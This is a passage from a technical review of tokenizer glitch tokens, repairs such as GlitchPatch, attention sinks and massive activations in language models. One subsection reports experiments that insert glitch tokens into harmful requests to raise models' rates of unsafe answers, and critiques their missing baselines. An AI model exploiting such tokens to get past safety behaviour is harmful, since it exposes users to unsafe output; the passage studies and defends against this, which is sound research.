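Results for English don't reliably predict results for other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six sets of tasks. Random splits lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B by about 24%, roughly twice the loss Zheng and colleagues found in English, though the tasks differed. Qwen3 8B lost 11% and Gemma 3 12B lost 10%. Scores fell sharply in Basque but stayed fairly stable in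 English.

Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences to fragmentation, the number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word. The damage tended to be greater in languages with more fragmented words. Most of it remained when they used only alternative splits of nearly the same length as the canonical one, so longer input doesn't explain it. But languages with fragmented words also tend to have less training data, and they did not separate the two effects. They also left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of their main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters.

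Their figures for Qwen3 8B give little support to their proposed remedy, extra training on varied splits. The best version raised accuracy on random splits from 71.8% to 74.8%, but it also raised accuracy on the canonical split from 78.3% to 81.8%. The relative loss was 8.5% before the training and 8.6% after it, so the model did not become less sensitive to the split.

### Finding out who inherits a fault

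The position paper *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) warns that flaws in a vocabulary become fixed and spread through training and deployment. This is true of faults in the vocabulary file, but other faults spread with the software or the model's weights.

To tell whether a fault lies in the tokenizer software, the vocabulary file or the model, the tester first encodes the same text with several versions and settings of the software, leaving the vocabulary file unchanged. If the IDs differ, the software or its settings are at least partly responsible. If the IDs agree but decoding them does not return the original text, the vocabulary file is the more likely cause. If decoding does return the original text and the model still fails, the tester should examine the model.

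| Location | Examples | Who inherits the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary file | Command R's emoji tokens, StarCoder2's missing byte, incomplete tokens | Every model that copies the file |
| Library or settings | Yi's HTML tags, control tokens read from user text, garbled streaming | Anyone who runs a model with that software and those settings |
| Model | Failure on unlikely byte pairs, sensitivity to alternative splits | Models built from the same weights, unless further training changes it |

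Some faults arise from two of these parts together. A model fails to copy some of the unlikely byte pairs that its vocabulary allows, and its training determines which ones. OLMo's unreachable whitespace tokens come from a conflict between vocabulary entries, which a library update made worse. A test report should therefore name the library version and settings as well as the model, because a library update can introduce or remove a fault without any change to the model's files.

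## Repairing glitch tokens

A developer who finds glitch tokens before training can still change the vocabulary. After training, the model depends on how its tokenizer splits text, so a repair has to change either the model or the token IDs it receives. Either change can make the model mishandle text it handled correctly before.

### Before training

The simplest precaution is to train the tokenizer on the same text as the model, as GPT-NeoX's developers did. Developers who reuse an existing vocabulary can at least run the round-trip test to find unreachable tokens and train a small trial model to see which embeddings stay untrained.

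Matching the data does not remove leftover merge fragments, because BPE keeps its intermediate steps anyway. Sun and colleagues propose a method called LiteToken to remove them. It tokenizes the text as usual, splits each leftover fragment back into the pieces that formed it, and runs the permitted merges again on the result. For example, the original tokenizer splits " corruptions" into " cor" and "ruptions", and LiteToken changes this to " corruption" and "s".

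Developers could apply LiteToken before training, but Sun and colleagues tested it only on finished models, without further training. Removing the leftover fragments did little harm in these tests. On web sentences that contain such a fragment, the average length for Qwen3-8B rose from 171.2 to 173.8 tokens. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83.3 to 82.9 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 80.6 to 80.4.

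The benefits are also small. Sun and colleagues wrote 10,000 questions with typing errors that force a leftover fragment into the input. LiteToken raised the score of Qwen3-8B on these questions from 79.7 to 80.2 and that of Qwen3-32B from 83.1 to 83.3. Sun and colleagues emphasize that typing errors lower the models' scores less with LiteToken (by 0.8 points instead of 1.8 for Qwen3-8B), but their figures imply that part of this improvement comes from a slightly lower score on the questions without errors.

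The saving in parameters is also smaller than the paper's estimate. Sun and colleagues calculate that dropping 10% of the vocabulary would remove 2.6% of the smallest Qwen3 model's parameters, but they found only 4,784 leftovers among Qwen's roughly 152,000 vocabulary entries. Removing that 3% would save closer to 0.8% of the parameters. They did not count glitch tokens before and after applying LiteToken, so its effect on the glitch rate is unknown.

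### Changing the model

Three published repairs change what happens inside a trained model. Each starts from a list of known glitch tokens, so none helps with tokens the search missed.

GlitchProber, which also detects glitch tokens, repairs them by correcting the model's activations while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues record activations in the feed-forward layers on a sample of normal tokens, then identify the neurons that are active for more than 99% of these tokens and those that are never active. When the model reads a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a constant to the neurons that should be active and divides the values of those that should be silent. This repaired an average of 50% of the glitch tokens in five older models, ranging from 38% in Mistral 7B to 63% in Llama 2 7B.

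The correction reduced Llama 2's general ability. Its score fell from 45.3% to 41.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 12.9% to 10.3% on a programming test. Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 repetition exercises lowered the scores much further, to 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 0.9% on the programming test.

GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* by Tang and colleagues, changes the embedding of each glitch token without training. It mixes the embedding with those of up to ten normal neighbours, trying proportions in steps of 0.1. The edit does not slow the model, but if the model has tied embeddings, it also changes how likely the model is to write the token. Another concern is that a token whose embedding is moved towards its neighbours may behave normally because the model treats it as a different word.

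Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, train a small add-on for the feed-forward layers near the model's output. It modifies two weight matrices in each of these layers:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

W is the original matrix, and A and B are narrow matrices learned from glitch tokens paired with correct answers. Their inner dimension r and the scaling factor α are both 4, so the fraction equals one. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise. A single listed token therefore activates the add-on for the whole prompt, while prompts without one run through the original model.

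Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.9%. Their training examples use the same prompt they used to identify the glitch tokens, so some of this success may come from training on the test prompt.

### Why deleting merge rules backfires

All three repairs require access to the model's internals. A developer who wants to avoid changing the model might instead delete the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the model receives smaller, familiar tokens.

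In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build the common word "Infrastructure". Without the merge rule that produces "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails on it.

Tang and colleagues tried this in their *GlitchPatch* experiments by deleting the rules for all known glitch tokens at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, the deletion repaired about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones, so the glitch rate rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. The deletion repaired a larger share of the glitch tokens than it broke of the normal ones, but the rate still rose because there are far more normal tokens.

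Deleting more rules, so that the glitch tokens split into smaller pieces, did not help. As the splits became finer, the share of repaired tokens went from 37% to 33% to 38% in Llama, and from 41% to 44% to 39% in Qwen. Damage to normal tokens grew at every step.

### GlitchPatch: choosing a split for each token

GlitchPatch, from October 2026, keeps all the merge rules. The tokenizer processes the text as usual, and a program then replaces the ID of each glitch token in the finished sequence with other IDs that decode to the same bytes. "Infrastructure" stays a single token because the tokenizer can still use "rastructure" to build it. The program replaces "rastructure" only where it remains as a token of its own.

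Tang and colleagues find the replacements with a search that they run once per model. For "rastructure", the search treats the boundaries of its 11 bytes as points on a line and connects two points whenever a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Any route from the first point to the last gives a possible replacement, such as ra + structure if "ra" and "structure" are both normal tokens. The pieces can be any normal tokens in the vocabulary, even ones the tokenizer never used to build the word.

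Testing every route would take too long, so the search ranks them by a rough score:

$$J(p) = \sum_{j} \hat f(v_j) + 0.5 \sum_{j} \hat f(v_{j-1}, v_j) + 0.02\,\Delta(p)$$

f̂ is the share of three short test prompts that the model fails, measured first for each piece v of the route p and then for each pair of neighbouring pieces. Δ is the number of tokens the route adds, at most eight. The search keeps the eight routes with the lowest scores and discards any that fail a repetition, spelling or counting check.

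The remaining routes face 12 further prompts, such as spelling the word backwards or picking it from a list. The search compares the results with those for the original token g and calculates the utility of each route:

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta(p)}{B}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| N_fix | Prompts that failed with the original token and now pass | |
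| N_reg | Prompts that passed with the original token and now fail | |
| m | Number of prompts | 12 |
| m₊ | Prompts that passed with the original token | |
| κ | Penalty for breaking a prompt | 2 |
| λ | Penalty for length | 0.02 |
| B | Most tokens a replacement may add | 8 |

Suppose the model passes 6 of the 12 prompts with "rastructure" as a single token. With ra + structure it passes 5 of the 6 it had failed, but fails one it had passed. The utility is

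$$U = \frac{5}{12} - 2\times\frac{1}{6} - 0.02\times\frac{1}{8} \approx 0.08$$

This is above the minimum of 0.05, so the search keeps the route as a candidate. With only 4 repaired prompts, the utility would be slightly negative and the search would reject the route. One broken prompt therefore cancels out four repaired ones in this example. The length penalty has little effect, since even eight extra tokens lower the utility by only 0.02.

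The route with the highest utility must then pass tests on four new prompts. If it fails any of them, "rastructure" keeps its original ID, and the search does not try the next-best route. Otherwise, the replacement goes into a table that the program checks whenever the model receives text.

The search accounts for most of the gain. When Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with the two pieces that formed it, without changing any other token, they repaired 42% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. GlitchPatch repaired 87.5%, or 73.8% when limited to pieces from the tokenizer's merge history. Another 5% of the model's glitch tokens can't be repaired this way, since many are single bytes or other short units that the vocabulary can't spell another way.

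### Comparing the four repairs

Tang and colleagues tested all four repairs on the full vocabularies of ten models. The table gives the averages.

| Repair | Access needed | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations during use | 24.6% | 0.024% | 2.2 hours | About 9% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding matrix | 58.4% | 0.012% | 4.3 hours | None |
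| GlitchCleaner | Feed-forward layers | 70.7% | 0.046% | 10.4 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs sent to the model | 85.1% | 0% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch performed best on every model, with repair rates from 80.5% to 91.0%, and reduced the average glitch rate from 14.9% to 2.3%. The zero in the table follows from the design, because the replacement table contains only glitch tokens and the test presents each normal token on its own. The model therefore receives the same input as before.

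Tang and colleagues tested whether replacing a glitch token disturbs the words around it. On three models, they asked 1,500 questions about normal words that stood near a repaired token. GlitchPatch turned 6 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones, which is no measurable harm. These questions are a better test of side effects than general benchmarks, because only 1.5% of the benchmark questions contained a token that GlitchPatch replaces.

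The ranking needs independent confirmation. Tang and colleagues tested their own method, chose its settings on one of the ten models and have not yet released the code. Five of GlitchPatch's six authors also worked on GlitchEdit, so GlitchEdit is not an outside competitor.

GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did much worse in Tang and colleagues' tests than in their developers' own. The models differ, and Tang and colleagues also count spelling and letter-counting failures, but GlitchCleaner's average is still only 68.3% when only repetition failures are counted. Some of the gap may come from how Tang and colleagues set up the rival methods. GlitchCleaner's gate should leave a prompt of normal tokens unchanged, yet they report 713 normal tokens that failed after the repair. Unless the test prompts contained listed glitch tokens, their version of GlitchCleaner must differ from the published one.

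The repair rates also overstate the benefit in use, because GlitchPatch selects its replacements with the same three kinds of task that measure its success, though with different wording. On five models, Tang and colleagues tried other tasks with 2,000 glitch tokens each:

| Task | Original model | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
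| Copy a sentence that contains the token | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Complete code that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |

GlitchPatch raised the average from 45.2% to 67.8%, which removes about 41% of the errors. This is a large improvement, and more than the other methods achieved. But about a third of the sentences still contained a mistake, and without a comparison group of normal tokens, we can't tell how many of those mistakes are related to glitch tokens.

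### Do glitch tokens cause the unsafe answers?

Tang and colleagues also put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and had a GPT model judge the answers. The GPT model agreed with two human judges on 93 of 100 answers. The original models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. GlitchPatch lowered the rate to 6.1%, GlitchEdit to 8.8%, GlitchCleaner to 15.6% and GlitchProber to 21.2%.

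The paper gives no rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, so the 23.4% cannot be attributed to the tokens. Mistral 7B had the highest rate, 30.9%, but it may answer many harmful requests however they are worded.

The drop to 6.1% is better evidence. GlitchPatch changes only the token IDs, not the text, so the way the text was split must have affected the answers. But an unfamiliar split could itself make a model more likely to refuse. If the models gave unsafe answers to 20% of plain requests, those with no added token, then the glitch tokens would have added little, and most of GlitchPatch's effect would be extra caution. If that rate were 6%, the glitch tokens would explain nearly all of the unsafe answers. A tester could find out by sending each request plain, with a normal token added, and with a glitch token in the same place.

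The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends heavily on the choice of requests. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report that GlitchEdit reduced unsafe answers from 96.4% to 2.9%. The starting rate is four times that in the GlitchPatch paper, although the later test was modelled on the earlier one. Neither figure measures how often a glitch token would lead to an unsafe answer in ordinary use.

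### One vocabulary, many patches

GlitchPatch needs a separate replacement table for each model, even when models share a tokenizer, because the table depends on how each model behaves. Tang and colleagues repaired 18,722 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, so its table has at least that many entries. The 70B model has the same vocabulary but only 15,878 glitch tokens. If someone used the 8B model's table with it, at least 2,844 entries would replace tokens that the larger model already handles correctly.

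The replacements might also fail. A piece that is normal in one model can be a glitch token in another, and two models may process the same split differently. Tang and colleagues do not report testing one model's table on another. They say that developers must rebuild the table whenever the weights or the tokenizer change, including after fine-tuning. Building it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors, not counting the search for glitch tokens that must come first.

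The possible spellings of "rastructure" depend only on the vocabulary, so a developer can list them once for all models that share it. Each model then needs its own tests to decide which pieces are safe and which spelling works best.

Users of a closed model's API usually cannot apply any of the four repairs, because the API accepts text and the provider controls the token IDs, so they can only change the text. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but when a space was added after "fort", it correctly described an icon library. The added space is harmless in a question like this, but it would break a product code or a variable name.

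## Measuring attention sinks and finding their cause

Attention sinks, unlike glitch tokens, occur on ordinary text with any tokenizer. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. In most language models, nearly all the weight then goes to the first token.

Suppose a head reads nine tokens. The eight content tokens each score 0 and the first token scores 6. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are

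$$\alpha_{\text{first}} = \frac{403}{403+8} \approx 98\% \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{403+8} \approx 0.24\%$$

The first token's value vector is usually short, so a head that puts most of its attention on that token is effectively turned off, adding almost nothing to the token it is updating.

If a program then drops the first token from memory, the other scores stay the same, but their weights must again sum to one. Each of the eight content tokens now gets 12.5%, about 51 times as much as before. A head that was switched off now adds the average of these irrelevant tokens at full strength.

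### Why sliding-window caches fail

While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. A long conversation can fill this memory, and the obvious remedy is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

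| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks instead of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Four extra tokens at the start of the text are enough to restore the model's performance, even if they are line breaks. The model depends on having tokens in that position, but which tokens they are makes little difference.

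Removing the first tokens from the cache harms some models far more than others. With only recent tokens in the cache, perplexity was 3,360 for Llama 2 7B and 460 for MPT-7B, but 21.6 for Pythia-12B and 17.9 for Falcon-7B, which both score about 12 with the first token restored. Restoring one token was enough for full recovery in all of these models except Llama 2 7B, which improved from 11.9 with one token to 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless write that models generally need several initial tokens. They suspect that Llama 2 spreads its sink across several tokens because its developers inserted start markers before cutting the training text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

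Their remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens in the cache permanently and numbers positions by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, the next token gets position 7 instead of 9. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens, and the method ran up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window at every step. But the model can't use anything that has left the cache, so stable perplexity doesn't mean it can still use the start of a long conversation.

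A tester can check any caching software by running a text longer than the cache and plotting the perplexity. A jump when the first token leaves the cache suggests that the sink was lost. Models trained with a sliding window from the start need a separate test, since they may have learned to work without the first token after it leaves the window.

### How to measure a sink

Attention maps show sinks clearly, but a model may have a thousand heads, so a tester needs a number. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, calculate the share of heads that have a sink on the first token:

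1. Take 100 texts and cut each to 64 tokens.
2. Run the model and save the attention weights of every head. Fast attention programs usually don't store these, so the tester has to select the slower standard version.
3. For each head, average the weight that the 64 tokens give to the first one.
4. Count the head as a sink head if the average is above 0.3.
5. Divide the number of sink heads by the number of heads, and average over the texts.

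For head h in layer l, with T tokens, L layers and H heads per layer, this is

$$\bar\alpha^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha^{\,l,h}_{i1} \qquad\qquad \text{Sink} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\bar\alpha^{\,l,h} > 0.3\right]$$

The length matters because early tokens have few others to attend to. A head that spreads its weight evenly gives the first token an average of 7.4% on a 64-token text but 34% on an 8-token text, where it would wrongly count as a sink head. The threshold is a convention, and Gu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose it. They found these rates:

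| Model | Base model, normal text | Base model, random tokens | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91.7% | | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 98.9% |

Sinks still appear when the text is a random string of tokens, so they do not depend on meaning. In the Llama and Mistral models, however, they disappear when the text is a single token repeated many times. Chat training has little effect on sinks. Even the tiny Pythia-14M has them. Larger Pythia models have more, but the other families that Gu and colleagues tested, including OPT and GPT-2, show no such trend.

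Sink rates from different papers may not be comparable. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, defines a sink as a token whose total incoming attention exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. Within a head, each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average token also receives a total of one. No token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could therefore exceed the average by a factor of more than 1,000, even if all the attention in every head went to it.

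Gu and colleagues' figures also cover only the first position, but other tokens can be sinks too. The survey lists full stops and other delimiters in language models, separator tokens in the older model BERT, and background patches in image models. To find these, a tester should calculate the average weight each position receives from the tokens after it.

### Massive activations

The vectors for sink tokens usually contain a few enormous values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the vectors passed from one block to the next, and defines a massive activation as a value larger than 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. A tester can find these by saving the vectors after each block and listing the entries with the largest absolute values.

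| Model | Largest values | Median | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | First token; delimiters; words such as "and" |

The values are always in the same few coordinates, such as 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B. They appear abruptly in an early layer and remain until near the final layer.

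Sun and colleagues then changed these values in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised the perplexity of Llama 2 13B from 4.88 to 5,729 and cut the 7B model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. But both models worked as well as before when each massive activation was replaced with its average over 100 texts, which suggests that these values carry almost no information about the text, even though the models depend on them.

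Several 2026 papers trace massive activations to the feed-forward part of an early block. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* identifies one layer in each model family where they first emerge. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the cause down to a single input coordinate, whose position is fixed for each model. When its value passes a threshold, the block's output becomes massive. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this happens because the block multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input, so doubling the input's strength in the right direction makes the output about four times as large.

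The next step, normalization, explains how massive activations can produce a sink. Most current models rescale each vector before attention by dividing it by its root mean square. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, of which two are 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest about 0.2. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2600^2 + 1500^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 47$$

After the division, the two large entries are about 55 and 32, and the others are about 0.004. Almost none of the token's content is left, and the vector is nearly the same for every text. The token's key is therefore nearly constant, so the heads can learn queries that match it. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B this key is shorter than other keys, but its score is high because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

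In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector grows sharply in the same layer where its attention does. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) takes this as a sign that the large vector triggers the sink. That may well be true of this model, but sinks can also exist without massive activations. Gu and colleagues trained a model that normalizes vectors after each block instead of before it. It still had sinks, but no massive activations in the vectors passed between blocks. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, likewise finds that the two no longer occur together when the normalization before each block is removed. A tester should therefore measure both.

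### The cost in low-precision arithmetic

To save memory, developers often store a model's numbers with 8 bits or fewer, a step they call quantization. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127. If a program uses one scale for a whole set of vectors from Llama 2 7B, the largest value, 2,622, must map to 127, and each step is worth

$$\frac{2622}{127} \approx 20.6$$

Any value smaller than 10.3 then rounds to zero. In Sun and colleagues' example, the 100th largest value is 10.6, so only about 100 of roughly 40,000 values would stay nonzero.

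Practical quantization programs avoid this by using many scales. With one scale per token, the rounding errors stay within the sink tokens. A program can also store the sink tokens at higher precision, which takes little extra memory because there are so few of them. Sun and colleagues mention quantization as a reason to care about massive activations but don't measure the loss. The tester should compare the model's perplexity before and after quantization and, if it rises sharply, check the sink tokens first.

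Sinks also make attention maps harder to interpret. A strong line from every word to the first token usually means that the head is doing little on that text, but it can be mistaken for a meaningful connection.

### Does softmax cause sinks?

Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to the rule that attention weights must sum to one. The first token is a convenient place for surplus weight because every later token can attend to it. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it requires training models without the rule.

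Gu and colleagues trained a series of small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 5 billion tokens each. They changed one feature at a time, which is close to the ideal test for a component-level quirk. The table gives the share of attention heads with a sink on the first token and the validation loss, a measure of prediction error.

| Attention design | Sink on first token | Loss |
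|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key (its value fixed at zero) | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Softmax with an extra learned value only | 17.5% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights divided by their sum | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights not divided | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid rows are the most informative. A sigmoid turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. Sinks appear when the model divides these numbers by their sum, and almost disappear when it doesn't. The data and the rest of the model are the same in both cases. (For the last row, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their sum afterwards, but only to calculate the sink rate.) The result held in models with 1 billion parameters, where the sink rate fell from 45.1% with softmax to 2.5% with undivided sigmoid weights. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 instead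 of 3.07. We can't tell from this whether the gap would grow in a model a hundred times larger.

Attention apparently has to go somewhere, and it tends to go to a position that adds nothing to the output. When Gu and colleagues added a learned key with an empty value, 73% of the heads used it as their sink instead of the first token. Adding a value without a key made no difference. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value, the sink moved back to the first token.

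The position encoding matters much less. Sinks appeared with all six schemes they tried, including RoPE and no position encoding at all.

Training still has a large influence. In the standard small model, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. They were weaker with low learning rates and vanished when Gu and colleagues repeated a small amount of data instead of using all 5 billion tokens. Increasing weight decay raised the sink rate from 15% to 41%, until the decay was so strong that the model hardly learned anything. The data also determine where the sink forms. Replacing the first token of each training text with a random one left the sink on the first token, but randomizing the first two tokens moved it to the second.

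So the sum-to-one rule creates the need for a sink, and training decides how strong it is and where it goes.

Models that do not write from left to right may depend much less on their sinks. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, and each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the sinks of such models moved from round to round. Blocking the strongest sinks caused only minor losses, whereas removing the first token from a left-to-right model can ruin its output.

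### What sinks do for a model

The sum-to-one rule explains why spare attention has to go somewhere, but not why a trained model has so much of it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information from other tokens into every token, and after many layers the tokens could become too alike to tell apart. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares this to stirring paints of many colours into one.

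A rough calculation shows how much a sink could help. Suppose a layer that gives all its attention to content moves each token a tenth of the way towards the average of the text. After 32 layers, the tokens keep only 0.9³², or about 3%, of their original differences. If a sink takes 98% of the attention, each layer moves them only 0.2% of the way, and about 94% of the differences remain. Real models also have feed-forward layers that can restore differences, so their tokens would not become this similar even without a sink.

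If Barbero and colleagues are right, models more prone to over-mixing should have stronger sinks. They report that sinks are influenced by context length, depth and how developers pack documents into training texts. Gu and colleagues' finding that small attention windows prevent sinks also fits, since a small window limits how many tokens each token can mix with. The sigmoid result is consistent with this explanation too, because a sigmoid head can limit mixing by giving every token a low weight. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since a model may switch heads off to avoid over-mixing and need a sink to do so because of the sum-to-one rule.

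Individual heads behave as expected under this account. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Another, in Llama 2 7B, is active on computer code but attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles.

### A proof that some tasks require a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this on-off behaviour into a mathematical task. Each sequence begins with a start token that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start token.

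The theorem covers a model with one softmax attention layer. As the largest error approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches 100% at every position other than the trigger. To see why, suppose the model gives 10% of its attention to a content token at some ordinary position. The output there has to be zero, so that token's value vector must be almost zero. (The proof uses shorter sequences to rule out several values cancelling.) A token has the same value vector whichever position attends to it, so this one would also contribute almost nothing at the trigger, and the average there would be wrong. Only the start token can have a value vector near zero without causing this error, so it has to take nearly all the weight at ordinary positions.

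Ran-Milo also constructs a solution without a sink. It uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. In experiments with one and two layers, the softmax models developed strong sinks and the ReLU models did not.

The title promises more than the theorem delivers. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The model consists only of attention layers, without the feed-forward parts of a real language model.
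- Start, trigger and ordinary tokens each carry a marker that identifies them.
- The content is random and comes from a continuous range of values.
- The model must get close to the exact answer on every possible input, not just on average.

The guarantee is also much weaker with several layers, since only one layer has to show a sink, and only at one position. The proof therefore doesn't explain why over 90% of the heads in a Llama model have sinks. It does show that sinks aren't always an accident of training, because if a softmax head has to output nothing until something triggers it, better training won't remove the sink.

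### How GPT-2 builds its sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how the smallest GPT-2 model produces the high score, which a proof of necessity does not show. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings. The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations, and the key matrices turn these into a key. This key points in the same direction as the query bias, a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. Every token therefore gives the first position a high score, whatever the text.

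They checked each step by disabling it on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code. The percentages are the average attention that tokens in the second half of a sample give to the first position, in layers 4 to 11 of 12.

| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 56.1% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 1.7% |
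| Remove the query biases | 25.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28.3% |
| Erase the three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations | 36.7% |
| Erase three random key-matrix columns | 56.3% |

The sink depends on the position vector and hardly at all on the token. Removing any one of the other parts still leaves 45% to 65% of the original attention, so none of them is essential by itself.

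Llama models have no position vectors, and many models have no query biases, but they still have sinks, so they must identify the first token in some other way. One signal available to any left-to-right model is that the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector never contains information from other tokens.

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different circuits produce sinks in different architectures. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also warns that similar-looking sinks can come from different computations. A developer who removes GPT-2's sink by editing its query biases therefore learns little about how to remove Llama's.

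### Are sinks a flaw?

There is a good case that sinks are useful. Softmax heads need a way to contribute almost nothing, and attending to the first token is an easy one. Removing the sink from a trained model can break it. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, heads stopped using the first token as a sink once they had an empty key to use instead, which we would not expect if the sink served no purpose.

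The case against sinks is that models with unnormalized sigmoid attention weights or a learned key predict text about as well and have no massive activations. A sink on a real token also wastes a position that every later token attends to. The start token can attend only to itself, so it carries no information about the prompt.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tried to use that place. They let the start token attend to the whole prompt in one layer while the model read it, and changed nothing else. On four image benchmarks, the average accuracy of four models rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. The standard deviations are about as large as the gains, so the evidence for a benefit is modest. The start token also became a less dominant sink once it carried information about the prompt.

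On balance, sinks are a sensible adaptation to a limitation of softmax, so finding them in a softmax model doesn't mean the model is faulty. However, the caching and quantization software around the model needs to preserve them. Developers can design new models to avoid sinks, though Gu and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether sinks help or harm performance on practical tasks.

### Designs that replace the sink

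OpenAI's gpt-oss models add one learned number b for each head to the softmax denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

With b = 6 and eight content tokens that score 0, each token receives 0.24%, as before, and the other 98% goes to no token. The number b is part of the model, so it remains when old tokens leave the cache, and their removal no longer turns the head on. This suits gpt-oss, in which every second layer attends only to the last 128 tokens.

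OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacks this term. The closest published test is of Gu and colleagues' learned key, which removed the sink from the first token without increasing the loss. A learned key differs slightly from b because its score depends on the query, while b is the same for every token a head processes. In a related design, Sun and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 model a learned key and a learned value. This model performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations, but a GPT-2 with a learned sink token at the start of the text still had them.

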